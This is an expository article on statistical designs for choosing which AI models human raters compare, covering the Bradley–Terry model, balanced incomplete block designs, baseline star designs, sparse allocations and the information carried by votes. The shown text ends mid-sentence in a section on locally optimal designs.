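# Balanced incomplete block designs for choosing which AI models human raters compare

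## What raters compare and what the votes estimate

The usual way to find out which AI language model answers open-ended requests better is to ask human raters. A rater reads two models' answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. Raters compare answers instead of scoring them because people score inconsistently. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) points out that the scale in people's heads varies between participants, and even from day to day for the same participant.

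Suppose an organisation wants to rank 20 models and can pay for 19,000 votes. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so an even split gives each pair 100 votes. The organisation could instead compare one familiar model with each of the other 19, using 1,000 votes per pair, or give most of the votes to the pairs that look closest in quality. The number of votes each pair gets is called the allocation, or design. In a balanced incomplete block design, every item appears equally often, and so does every pair. A theorem in classical statistics shows that, under stated conditions, this design gives the smallest variance for a given number of comparisons. Whether that helps the organisation depends on what it wants the votes to estimate.

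### Where the votes come from

Many votes come from arenas, public sites where anyone can judge. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one, which began collecting votes in April 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can vote for one, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting until they can pick a winner. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking, and the site draws two new models after every vote, even within the same chat.

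On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes. Those models form 90,951 pairs, so an even split would give each pair about 102 votes, almost the same as in the 20-model example. The actual split is far from even. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that the site retires older models from its battles, so a model from 2023 will hardly ever have been paired with one from 2026. Arena also adjusts how often it draws the remaining models.

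*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, a paid labelling project run by the chip maker NVIDIA. The team took prompts from existing collections of user conversations and had two models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed work experience in software. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most, discarded the sample if even those were far apart, and otherwise averaged them. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part, and 40,476 samples remained after filtering.

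The organiser of an arena chooses which models to pair, but doesn't choose the visitors or the prompts they enter. The organiser of a labelling project can choose the models, the prompts and the raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) contrasts hired annotators, whom a company can monitor, with ordinary users, some of whom vote almost at random.

### From votes to scores

Even careful raters disagree with each other and with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The test was small and its scale also allowed "about the same", but it shows why statisticians treat a vote as a random event. On a leaderboard, differences between prompts add more randomness, since model A may do better on one question and model B on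 the next.

The standard description of this chance is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model one number, its score $s$, and sets the probability that A beats B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

The odds of a win are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under this formula, the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is $s_A - s_B$. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, in a paper whose full title begins "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs", according to the documentation of the ranking software Evalica.

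The Bradley–Terry formula also follows from assumptions about how raters choose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that every answer has a true value, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the rater picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. A normal distribution instead gives a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which usually fits data about equally well.

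Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is set by convention. Leaderboards usually also rescale the scores to the Elo scale from chess. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7 points. Arena then adds 1,000 to every score and calls the whole conversion a "purely cosmetic transformation".

On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means odds of 1.78 to 1, so the stronger model wins 64% of votes. With a lead of 400 points, it wins 91%. The top two models on Arena's list of November 22 were much closer, at 1,527 and 1,520 points, and a gap of 7 points implies that the first beats the second in 51% of votes. Even against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, the formula predicts that the leader wins only 78% of votes.

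Twenty AI models have 190 pairwise win probabilities, which could in principle take any values. The Bradley–Terry model simplifies this drastically by deriving all 190 from 20 scores, only 19 of which are free because the zero point is arbitrary. As a result, no set of scores can describe a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

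### How votes on two pairs inform a third

What the simplification buys is indirect evidence. Because log-odds are differences of scores, they add up along a chain:

$$s_A - s_C = (s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C).$$

If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if no rater has compared A with C.

Indirect evidence is weaker than direct evidence. When a pair has $n$ votes and a win probability of $p$, the variance of its estimated log-odds is about $1/(np(1-p))$, as long as $n$ is not small. For two evenly matched models and 100 votes, the variance is 0.04 and the standard error is 0.2, or 35 Elo points. If A and C are compared only through a third model B, with 100 votes for each of the two evenly matched pairs, the variances add to 0.08 and the standard error is 49 points. Fifty direct votes between A and C would give the same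 precision as those 200 indirect votes.

With more models there are many chains, and a matrix keeps track of them. Write $w_{AB} = n_{AB}\,p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})$ for the weight of the evidence on the pair A–B, and likewise for the other pairs. For three models, the information matrix is

$$
\begin{pmatrix}
w_{AB}+w_{AC} & -w_{AB} & -w_{AC}\\
-w_{AB} & w_{AB}+w_{BC} & -w_{BC}\\
-w_{AC} & -w_{BC} & w_{AC}+w_{BC}
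\end{pmatrix}.
$$

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives the same entries, up to a scaling factor. MLE stands for maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of scores that makes the observed votes most probable. Each diagonal entry is the total evidence on one model, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the evidence on one pair. With three equal models and 100 votes on every pair, each diagonal entry is 50 and every other entry is −25. Every row sums to zero because the votes give no information about the common level of the scores. The matrix therefore has no ordinary inverse, but it has a generalised inverse, which gives the variance of every difference between scores.

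A matrix of this form is called a graph Laplacian. The graph has a dot for each model and a weighted line for each pair that raters compared. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat this graph as an electrical network in which each line is a wire with conductance proportional to its weight. If one unit of current enters at A and leaves at C, the voltage between them is the effective resistance, which equals the approximate variance of the estimated difference between A and C. The variance can then be calculated with the school rules for circuits instead of the matrix. In the example with 100 votes on every pair, the direct wire from A to C has a conductance of 25. The path through B has two such wires in series, so its conductance is 12.5. The total is 37.5, so a third of the evidence about A and C comes from votes on other pairs. The variance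 is 1/37.5, and the standard error falls from 35 points to 28.

The circuit also makes it easy to compare vote allocations. Here are three ways to allocate 300 votes among three equally strong models, with the standard error of each difference in Elo points.

| Votes on A–B, B–C, A–C | A–B | B–C | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 150, 150, 0 | 28 | 28 | 40 |
| 0, 0, 300 | no estimate | no estimate | 20 |

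Moving the votes from A–C to the other two pairs does not make the estimates for those pairs more precise. A–B gains information from direct votes but loses the same amount from indirect ones, and the variance for A–C doubles. Putting every vote on A–C is best if that is the only comparison of interest, but then B cannot be ranked.

If 20 models are equally strong and each pair gets 100 votes, every difference has a standard error of 11 points, and nine tenths of the evidence on any pair comes from votes on other pairs. If the organisation instead compares 19 of the models with one familiar model, at 1,000 votes each, the standard error is again 11 points for differences from the familiar model, but about 16 points for differences between any two of the other models.

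These calculations assume equally strong models. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even match and 0.083 at a gap of 400 points, so a vote on the uneven pair carries a third of the weight, and equal numbers of votes no longer provide equal evidence. The votes must also connect all the models, because two models with no chain of votes between them can't be scored relative to each other. Even a connected network can fail, because a model that has won all its votes gets an infinite score. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding both problems, which goes back to a 1957 result by Lester Ford. For every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten one in the other.

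### Scoring models and training a reward model

So far the votes have served to score a fixed list of models. Developers also use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer to any prompt a number. They then use those numbers to train a language model or to pick the best of several answers. The formula looks almost the same. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

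A leaderboard of 20 models requires estimating 19 numbers. A reward model replaces the scores with a function $r$, which has to be estimated in full, including its values for prompts nobody has typed yet and answers from models nobody has built.

Sun and colleagues compare leaderboard ranking with reward modelling. Their leaderboard example has 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model, and requires no prediction. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ answers have only $N/2$ votes. The comparison graph then consists of separate pairs with no chains between them, and the methods of the previous pages could not rank one pair's answers against another's. The solution is to describe each answer by features, usually an embedding (a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text), and learn how the features relate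 to preference. Sports analysts similarly rate a new team by its players before its first match.

Both paid raters' comparisons and arena visitors' votes can be used to rank models or to train a reward model. Scale AI's *Methodology* describes how the data-labelling company has its own evaluators compare answers and fits a Bradley–Terry ranking to the results. Arena trains a reward model on millions of its visitors' votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it has used that model since July 30, 2026 to score new AI models before enough people have voted on them. In a test on models released after the training data ended, Arena found a rank correlation above 0.98 between these early scores and the ones from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, the reward model picked the better one over 90% of the time.

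The same votes can be used to build a leaderboard and to train a reward model, but the best allocation of votes for one may not be the best for the other. For a leaderboard, 100 votes between A and B are repeated measurements of a single number, and the organiser has to decide how many to collect for each pair. A reward model is trained on them as 100 separate comparisons between particular texts, and the calculation need not include the names of the models that produced those texts. An even split over the 190 pairs could still leave whole kinds of prompts uncovered. A pair whose order is already known may be worth many more votes if its answers differ in ways that the reward model has yet to learn.

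## Balanced designs and the variance they guarantee

Deciding how to divide votes when scoring a fixed list of models is a version of a problem that agricultural statisticians faced in the 1930s, when they had more crop varieties to test than would fit side by side in one field. Two plots in the same field share soil and weather, so their yields are easy to compare, but plots in different fields also differ for reasons unrelated to the varieties. A group of plots with shared conditions is called a block, and many other experiments have blocks too. *Using graphs to find the best block designs* (Bailey and Cameron, 2011) gives the examples of hospitals that each treat several patients and days on which a factory runs a machine between recalibrations. When raters judge AI models, the block is usually the pair of answers shown for one prompt, so it holds two models.

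### Counting items, blocks and pairs

Frank Yates introduced balanced incomplete block designs for crop trials in 1936. Five numbers describe such a design. There are $v$ items and $b$ blocks, and each block holds $k$ different items. Each item appears in $r$ blocks, and each pair of items appears together in $\lambda$ blocks. "Incomplete" means that $k$ is smaller than $v$, so no block holds every item. Two identities connect the numbers:

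$$vr = bk, \qquad r(k-1) = \lambda(v-1).$$

Both sides of the first identity count the places in all the blocks. Both sides of the second count the pairings that involve one given item. That item appears in $r$ blocks with $k-1$ others in each, which gives $r(k-1)$ pairings. It also appears with each of the remaining $v-1$ items $\lambda$ times, which gives $\lambda(v-1)$.

Seven items, A to G, can be arranged in seven blocks of three: ABD, ACG, AEF, BCE, BFG, CDF and DEG. Each item appears in three blocks and each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one, so $r = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$.

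For many other combinations, no balanced design exists. Eight items in blocks of three, with every pair appearing together once, would require each item to appear in three and a half blocks. Sixteen items in blocks of six give whole numbers, with three appearances per item and eight blocks in all, but they violate Fisher's inequality, $b \ge v$. The inequality can be proved by representing the design as a table with a row for each item and a column for each block, with a 1 where the block contains the item and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the table by its transpose gives a matrix with $r$ on the diagonal and $\lambda$ everywhere else. This matrix has rank $v$, so the table must have at least $v$ columns. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Forty-three items in 43 blocks of seven, with every pair appearing together once, would satisfy all of them, but no such design exists.

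With blocks of two ($k = 2$), a design is balanced exactly when every pair of models is compared equally often, and the identities become $r = \lambda(v-1)$ and $b = \lambda v(v-1)/2$. For 20 models, the number of comparisons must be a multiple of 190, so the organisation with 19,000 votes can have a balanced design, with $\lambda = 100$ and each model in 1,900 comparisons.

### Measurements in blocks

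The classical theorem is about measurements such as crop yields, not wins and losses. It assumes that the measurement on item $i$ in block $j$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \tau_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\tau_i$ is the effect of the item, $\beta_j$ the effect of the block and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The item effects play the part of the models' scores. In a block of two, subtracting one measurement from the other removes the block effect and leaves the difference between the two items plus an error with variance $2\sigma^2$. That is the variance of one comparison, and it serves as the unit for most of what follows.

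Least squares then gives the estimate of each difference that has the smallest variance among all unbiased estimates linear in the measurements. As with votes, that variance comes from the Laplacian $L$ of the comparison graph, except that for measurements in blocks of two every comparison has a weight of 1. If $L^-$ is its generalised inverse, the variance of the estimated difference between items $i$ and $j$ is

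$$V_{ij} = \left(L^-_{ii} + L^-_{jj} - 2L^-_{ij}\right) \times 2\sigma^2.$$

The bracket is the effective resistance between $i$ and $j$ when every comparison is a wire with a resistance of one ohm.

Blocks have a cost, because some of the information in the measurements goes into separating the items from the blocks. In a balanced design with blocks of size $k$, every difference has variance $2k\sigma^2/(\lambda v)$. If one block could hold all the items, the same $r$ measurements per item would give $2\sigma^2/r$. The ratio of the complete-block variance to the balanced one is the efficiency factor:

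$$\frac{\lambda v}{rk} = \frac{v(k-1)}{k(v-1)}.$$

The efficiency factor is 7/9, or 78%, for the seven items in triples, and only 10/19, or 53%, for 20 models in pairs. Larger blocks give more precise estimates from the same number of measurements. With seven items and 42 measurements, 14 balanced triples give each estimated difference a variance of $3\sigma^2/7$, while 21 pairs give $4\sigma^2/7$. A rater who reads three answers at once would provide more information per answer than one who reads two, if the rater judged each answer as carefully as in a pair.

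### The theorem and its proof

Twenty models have 190 pairwise variances, and an allocation that lowers one may raise another. Statisticians use the Laplacian's eigenvalues to reduce these variances to a single number. One eigenvalue is always zero because every row of the Laplacian sums to zero. Each of the other $v-1$ eigenvalues, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{v-1}$, measures the information about one contrast, a combination of scores whose coefficients sum to zero. The variance of the contrast for $\theta_i$ is proportional to $1/\theta_i$.

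An A-optimal design has the smallest average variance of the pairwise differences, which means the smallest sum of the inverses $1/\theta$. A D-optimal design has the smallest joint confidence region, which means the largest product of the eigenvalues. An E-optimal design has the largest smallest eigenvalue, which minimizes the variance of the worst-estimated contrast. Bailey and Cameron consider A-optimality the natural choice for items that differ in kind, such as crop varieties, and AI models also differ in kind. Industrial statisticians, who vary quantities of substances, often prefer D-optimality because its ranking of designs does not depend on the units.

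A. M. Kshirsagar proved in 1958 that if a balanced incomplete block design exists for given values of $v$, $b$ and $k$, it is A-optimal among all designs with those values. Mote (1958), in *On a Minimax Property of a Balanced Incomplete Block Design*, showed that it also maximises the lowest efficiency of any contrast. In 1975 Jack Kiefer extended the result to a whole family of criteria, which minimise

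$$\left(\frac{\theta_1^{-p} + \dots + \theta_{v-1}^{-p}}{v-1}\right)^{1/p}$$

for any positive $p$. Setting $p = 1$ gives A-optimality, and letting $p$ go to zero or infinity gives D- or E-optimality.

With blocks of two, each comparison adds 1 to two diagonal entries of the Laplacian, one for each model. After $N$ comparisons the diagonal sums to $2N$, whichever pairs the organiser chose. The eigenvalues also sum to $2N$, so the $v-1$ nontrivial eigenvalues have the same total under every allocation.

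For a fixed total, the sum of the inverse eigenvalues is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal. If they are unequal, moving a little from a large one to a small one lowers the inverse of the small one by more than it raises the inverse of the large one, so the sum falls. The same argument works for any other positive $p$.

Balance makes the nontrivial eigenvalues equal. If every pair has $\lambda$ comparisons, the Laplacian is $L = \lambda(vI - J)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix full of ones. Multiplying $J$ by a contrast gives zero, because the contrast's coefficients add up to zero. The Laplacian therefore multiplies every contrast by $\lambda v$, so all the nontrivial eigenvalues equal $\lambda v$. For larger blocks, the proof also needs the fact that the sum of the eigenvalues is largest when no block contains the same item twice.

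The three ways of dividing 300 comparisons among three models show the argument in numbers.

| Comparisons on A–B, B–C, A–C | Nontrivial eigenvalues | Sum of inverses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 300 and 300 | 0.0067 | 90,000 |
| 150, 150, 0 | 150 and 450 | 0.0089 | 67,500 |
| 0, 0, 300 | 0 and 600 | infinite | 0 |

The eigenvalues add up to 600 in each row, and the even split is best on all three criteria.

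Kiefer's argument also applies beyond block designs. *On optimality of designs with three distinct eigenvalues* (2012) restates his condition for any class of designs: the nontrivial eigenvalues must all be equal and their total as large as possible. *Optimality of neighbor-balanced designs for total effects* uses the same condition for experiments in which a treatment also affects its neighbours. Conversely, Thompson (1956) proved in *A Note on the Balanced Incomplete Block Designs* that an incomplete block design must be balanced if it estimates all the item effects with equal variances and equal covariances. Under this linear model, an organiser who wants equal precision for every pair of AI models must therefore use an even split.

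### What the theorem assumes

Cakiroglu and Cameron (2019) state the first two of these premises explicitly in *Optimal BIBD-extended designs*. The others are part of the theorem's setup.

- Effects are additive. An item has the same advantage in every block, and the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences along any chain that joins them. A model that is better at code and worse at poetry does not fit this description if the prompts include both.
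- Errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each comparison then adds the same amount of information, which is why the total depends only on $N$. Votes do not quite satisfy this, because a vote between two unequal models carries less information than a vote between equals.
- The organiser has a fixed budget, in the form of a set number of blocks of one size. An unbalanced design with more blocks can be better than a balanced one with fewer, so the theorem does not settle the matter if some comparisons are cheaper than others.
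- The organiser decides on the whole plan in advance. Under the linear model the variances depend only on which items meet, and anyone can calculate them before the first measurement. The theorem does not cover a plan that changes with the results.
- All differences are equally interesting. The criteria would not change if the models swapped names, so they give no extra weight to the top of a ranking or to a particular rival.
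- A balanced design exists for the budget. For 20 models in pairs, that means a multiple of 190 comparisons.

### The variance of each difference

With every nontrivial eigenvalue equal to $\lambda v$, the effective resistance between any two models is $2/(\lambda v)$. The total number of comparisons is $N = \lambda v(v-1)/2$, so $\lambda v = 2N/(v-1)$, and each difference has

$$\text{variance} = \frac{v-1}{N} \times \text{variance of one comparison}.$$

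For 20 models and 19,000 comparisons, the factor is 19/19,000, or 0.001. The organisation compares each pair only 100 times, but it estimates each of the 190 differences as precisely as it would from 1,000 comparisons of that pair alone.

In the electrical picture, the other 900 come from detours through the 18 other models. The direct wire between models A and C has a conductance of 100. Each detour consists of two such wires in series, so its conductance is 50. When a battery connects A and C, the 18 other models all have the same voltage by symmetry, so no current flows between them and the conductances of the detours add. The total conductance is $100 + 18 \times 50 = 1{,}000$.

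A single vote between two equally strong models has a variance of about 4 in log-odds. Multiplying this by the factor of 0.001 gives a variance of about 0.004, which matches the standard error of 11 Elo points found earlier for the even split.

Since $N = vr/2$, the factor $(v-1)/N$ is also close to $2/r$ when there are many models, so precision depends on the number of votes per model and hardly at all on the number per pair. Arena's list of November 22, 2026 had about 43,000 votes per model, divided evenly, but only 102 per pair. For 427 equally strong models, that even split would have given every difference a standard error of about 2.4 Elo points.

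The formula, $(v-1)/N$ times the variance of one comparison, is also a lower bound on the average variance of any allocation of $N$ comparisons, even when no balanced design fits that $N$. *Optimal Resistor Networks* (Johnson and Walters, 2022) gives a simple argument. If two networks have the same total conductance, the network halfway between them has an average resistance no higher than the mean of their average resistances. Relabelling the models in an allocation doesn't change its average resistance, and averaging the allocation over every possible relabelling gives the even split. The even split is therefore at least as good as the original allocation, although it may require fractions of a comparison.

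### Comparing every model with one baseline

Bailey and Cameron remark that scientists tend to prefer designs that compare everything with one familiar item, because that is how they learned to do experiments. For the 20 models, this is the earlier allocation with 1,000 comparisons for each baseline pair, and its graph is a star with the baseline in the middle.

The star estimates each model's difference from the baseline as precisely as the even split does, with a resistance of 1/1,000. The other models are connected to each other only through the baseline, so the remaining 171 differences have twice the variance they have under the even split.

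Ten times as many votes on the baseline pairs bring no gain because of a theorem that R. M. Foster published in 1948. In a connected design, the effective resistances between the two models in each comparison always add up to $v - 1$. The average variance over the comparisons actually made is therefore $(v-1)/N$, however uneven the allocation. In the star, every comparison involves the baseline, and by symmetry each baseline pair has exactly this variance. The even split gives this same variance to every pair.

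An organiser who cares only about the baseline can still do better than both. Suppose that each baseline pair gets $a$ comparisons and every other pair gets $c$. The average variance of the differences from the baseline is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{a} + \frac{18}{a + 19c}, \qquad \text{with } 19a + 171c = 19{,}000.$$

The minimum is at about 378 comparisons for each baseline pair and 69 for each of the others.

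| Allocation of 19,000 comparisons | Per baseline pair | Per other pair | Variance, baseline and another | Variance, two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 100 | 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Star | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| Best for baseline differences | 378 | 69 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 |

The mixed allocation cuts the variance of the baseline differences by 30%, because comparisons among the other models give indirect information about how each differs from the baseline. The even split is therefore no longer optimal when some differences matter more than others, though in this example the star is not optimal either.

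The star is the best design for the narrower question of how a baseline compares with the average of all the other items. *E- and R-optimality of block designs for treatment-control comparisons* (Rosa, 2018) proves that the E-optimal designs for comparisons with a baseline give half of every block to the baseline and share the other half equally among the remaining items. In blocks of two, that is a star. The paper also shows that these designs give the smallest variance for the difference between the baseline and the average of the others. For 20 models, that variance is 1/19,000 with the star and 1/1,900 with the even split. The star therefore suits a company that only wants to know whether a batch of new models is better on average than its current one.

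If the items have a known order and only the differences between neighbours matter, the best shares change again. *Efficient Designs in Small Blocks for Comparing Consecutive Pairs of Treatments* (2014) calculates A-optimal shares for this case. With ten items, an even split would give each of the 45 pairs 2.2% of the comparisons. The optimal design gives 8.8% to the pair made up of the first and second items, 2.2% to the first and third, and 1.1% to the first and fourth.

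AI developers often use stars in automatic evaluation, where a language model replaces the human rater. The benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both compare every model with a single anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had five AI judges compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on 750 prompts. They then re-ranked the models using only the comparisons with one anchor, repeating this for each of the 22 models. They measured agreement with the all-pairs ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, τ was 0.96 for the best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.82 for the worst, OpenAI's o3.

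The model o3 was also the strongest of the 22. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and the judge's verdicts on those prompts gave hardly any information about how the others ranked. A linear measurement would not have this problem, since a yield far below the baseline is measured as precisely as one close to it. Each anchor ranking used an eleventh of the comparisons behind the all-pairs ranking, so part of the disagreement may be sampling error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise avoiding anchors where possible, and otherwise choosing one of middling strength.

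More comparisons reduce the star design's extra variance, but they don't help if the effects are not additive. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that AI judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that a ranking based on one baseline can change when the baseline does. It proposes comparing every pair in a round robin, then fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The fitted scores still cannot represent a cycle, but they no longer depend on one arbitrary baseline.

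### Budgets too small for balance

A balanced design for 427 models needs at least 90,951 comparisons. A public site can collect that many, but it is impractical if each comparison takes an expert an hour. When there are too few comparisons to cover every pair, the natural substitute is a regular-graph design, in which each model appears equally often and the number of times each pair is compared differs by at most one between pairs.

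Small designs can be compared on the D-criterion by counting spanning trees, which are sets of $v-1$ comparisons that connect all $v$ items. By Kirchhoff's theorem, the product of the nontrivial eigenvalues equals $v$ times the number of spanning trees, so the D-optimal design has the most trees. In the example with 300 comparisons among three models, the even split has $3 \times 100 \times 100 = 30{,}000$ trees, while the chain from A through B to C has $150 \times 150 = 22{,}500$.

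Bailey and Cameron compare designs for eight items and 12 comparisons, fewer than half of the 28 pairs. The best one that they show is the Möbius ladder. Place the eight items on a ring and compare each with its two neighbours and with the item opposite. The runner-up is a cube, with an item at each corner and a comparison along each edge. They also include an unequal design known as $K_{2,6}$, which compares each of two items with each of the other six. The eigenvalues of the three graphs give these values, in units of the variance of one comparison:

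| Design | Average variance | Spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius ladder | 0.684 | 392 |
| Cube | 0.690 | 384 |
| $K_{2,6}$ | 0.798 | 192 |

The floor, $(v-1)/N$, is 0.583, and the ladder comes within about 17% of it. The ladder and the cube are equally good for practical purposes. The unequal design is worse than both, but it beats many designs in which every item appears exactly three times, because losing one or two comparisons can disconnect those designs. Avoiding repeated pairs does not guarantee a good design either, since one regular design without repeats ranks only eighth among the regular designs by average variance.

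Some small budgets have an exact solution. Ching-Shui Cheng proved in 1978 that if the items divide into two equal groups, and each pair across the groups is compared exactly one more time than each pair within a group, the design is optimal on every criterion in Kiefer's family. With 20 models and 100 comparisons, the organiser can split the models into two groups of ten and compare every model in one group once with every model in the other. Although models in the same group are never compared directly, the average variance is 0.195, against a floor of 0.19.

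Cheng, Masaro and Wong showed in 1985 that, for blocks of two, every D-optimal design is nearly balanced once the number of comparisons passes a certain threshold. The number of times each item appears varies by at most one across items, and the number of times a given item meets each of the others also varies by at most one. Nobody has found a case in which the threshold is higher than $v-1$, the smallest number of comparisons that can connect all $v$ items.

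A-optimal designs behave differently when comparisons are very scarce. With $v-1$ comparisons, every connected design is a tree and has exactly one spanning tree, so all of them score the same on the D-criterion. The A-criterion favors the star, because the resistance between two items in a tree is the number of steps between them, and the star has the smallest average distance. With one more comparison, the two criteria can disagree. The D-optimal design for $v$ items and $v$ comparisons is always a ring, but the A-optimal design is a ring only for up to eight items. For nine to 11 items, it is a square with all the remaining items attached to one corner. At 12 items, this design ties with a triangle that has the remaining items attached in the same way, and from 13 items onwards the triangle design is A-optimal.

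With 20 models and 20 comparisons, models on opposite sides of a ring are ten steps apart, and the average variance is 3.5 times that of one comparison. In the triangle with 17 attached models, no two models are more than two steps apart, and the average is 1.83. The ring has 20 spanning trees and the triangle design has three. The E-criterion favors the triangle design, or a star in which one comparison is repeated. But if one of the 17 attached models loses its only comparison, it drops out of the ranking, whereas the ring stays connected after losing any one comparison.

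Bailey and Cameron write that statisticians found these results "initially quite shocking". They were so used to equal replication that when a computer search in 1980 returned nearly star-shaped designs, some readers assumed the program had an error. Genetics researchers, who compare samples two at a time on microarrays, found the same designs by computer in 2001.

Johnson and Walters studied designs between these extremes when the number of items is large. They constructed a mixture with an average variance below 1.291 at 1.5 comparisons per item, where star-like and regular designs both have an average variance of 4/3. The best designs therefore don't switch directly from star-like to regular at that point, as had seemed likely. Johnson and Walters also proved that below 1.125 comparisons per item, the best designs leave a fixed share of the items with a single comparison. Above about 1.92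 comparisons per item, that share shrinks to zero as the number of items grows.

Leaderboards are far beyond that range, so another of their results is more useful there. If every item is compared with $d$ others, chosen at random so that all items appear equally often, the average variance for a large number of items is about $(d-1)/(d-2)$ times the floor. If each of 427 equally strong models were compared with only ten others, raters would compare 2,135 pairs instead of 90,951. For the same total number of votes, the average variance would be only about an eighth higher than with the even split.

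Leftover comparisons matter even less. With 19,050 votes for 20 models, the organiser can give each pair 100 votes and have 50 left over. J. A. John and T. J. Mitchell conjectured in 1977 that regular-graph designs are always optimal where they exist. Cakiroglu and Cameron report that the conjecture is false in general, but that Cheng proved it in 1992 for a large enough number of blocks. They also examine the sparse designs that the A- and D-criteria rank differently, and find that the difference disappears after adding full rounds in which every pair is compared. The 50 extra votes should therefore go to 50 different pairs, with each model in five of them.

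## Votes instead of measurements

The proof that balanced designs are best relies on every allocation giving the same total information. With votes, the total depends on which pairs are compared, because votes between unequal models are less informative. The organiser can't fully correct for this in advance, because they are collecting the votes to find out which models are unequal.

### The information in one vote

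Write a vote as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. If A wins with probability $p$, the vote has variance $p(1-p)$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a small increase in the score difference $s_A - s_B$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that increase. The information in the vote about the score difference is the square of this slope divided by the variance:

$$\frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

A vote on a lopsided pair, where one model usually wins, gives less information about the difference in scores than a vote on an even pair. Votes on a lopsided pair are less noisy, but the win probability also changes less when the scores change. Information is proportional to the square of that rate of change and only inversely proportional to the variance of the vote, so the lower sensitivity outweighs the lower noise.

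| Gap in Elo points | Stronger model wins | Information per vote | Votes needed to match 100 votes on an even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 109 |
| 222 | 78% | 0.170 | 147 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 303 |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 2,550 |

The loss is small for gaps of up to about 100 points and then grows quickly, but it applies to scores, not win rates. A hundred votes give the win rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points for an even pair and 2.9 for a pair 400 points apart. An organisation that only wants to know how often its new model beats its old one therefore has no reason to avoid a lopsided pair.

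If all the models are equally strong, each pair's weight in the Laplacian is a quarter of its number of votes. The Laplacian is then a quarter of the classical one, and the optimality theorem holds without change. The variance of each difference under an even split is

$$\frac{4(v-1)}{N}$$

in squared log-odds. With 50 models and 100,000 votes, this is 0.00196, which corresponds to a standard error of 7.7 Elo points for any difference.

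### Designs that depend on the answer

When the scores differ, the weights depend on them, and so does the best allocation. Statisticians call an allocation locally optimal if it is best for a particular set of true scores. The organiser would need to know those scores to choose it.

Most work on locally optimal designs for the Bradley–Terry model uses the D-criterion, which minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* (Graßhoff and Schwabe, 2006) shows that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the scores, and solves the three-item case completely. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) extends the analysis to four items, and for some designs to any number.

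Both build on the equivalence theorem of Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz, which makes it possible to check a proposed allocation without searching through the others. Let $V_{ij}$ be the variance of the estimated difference between models $i$ and $j$ after $N$ votes. The allocation is D-optimal if and only if

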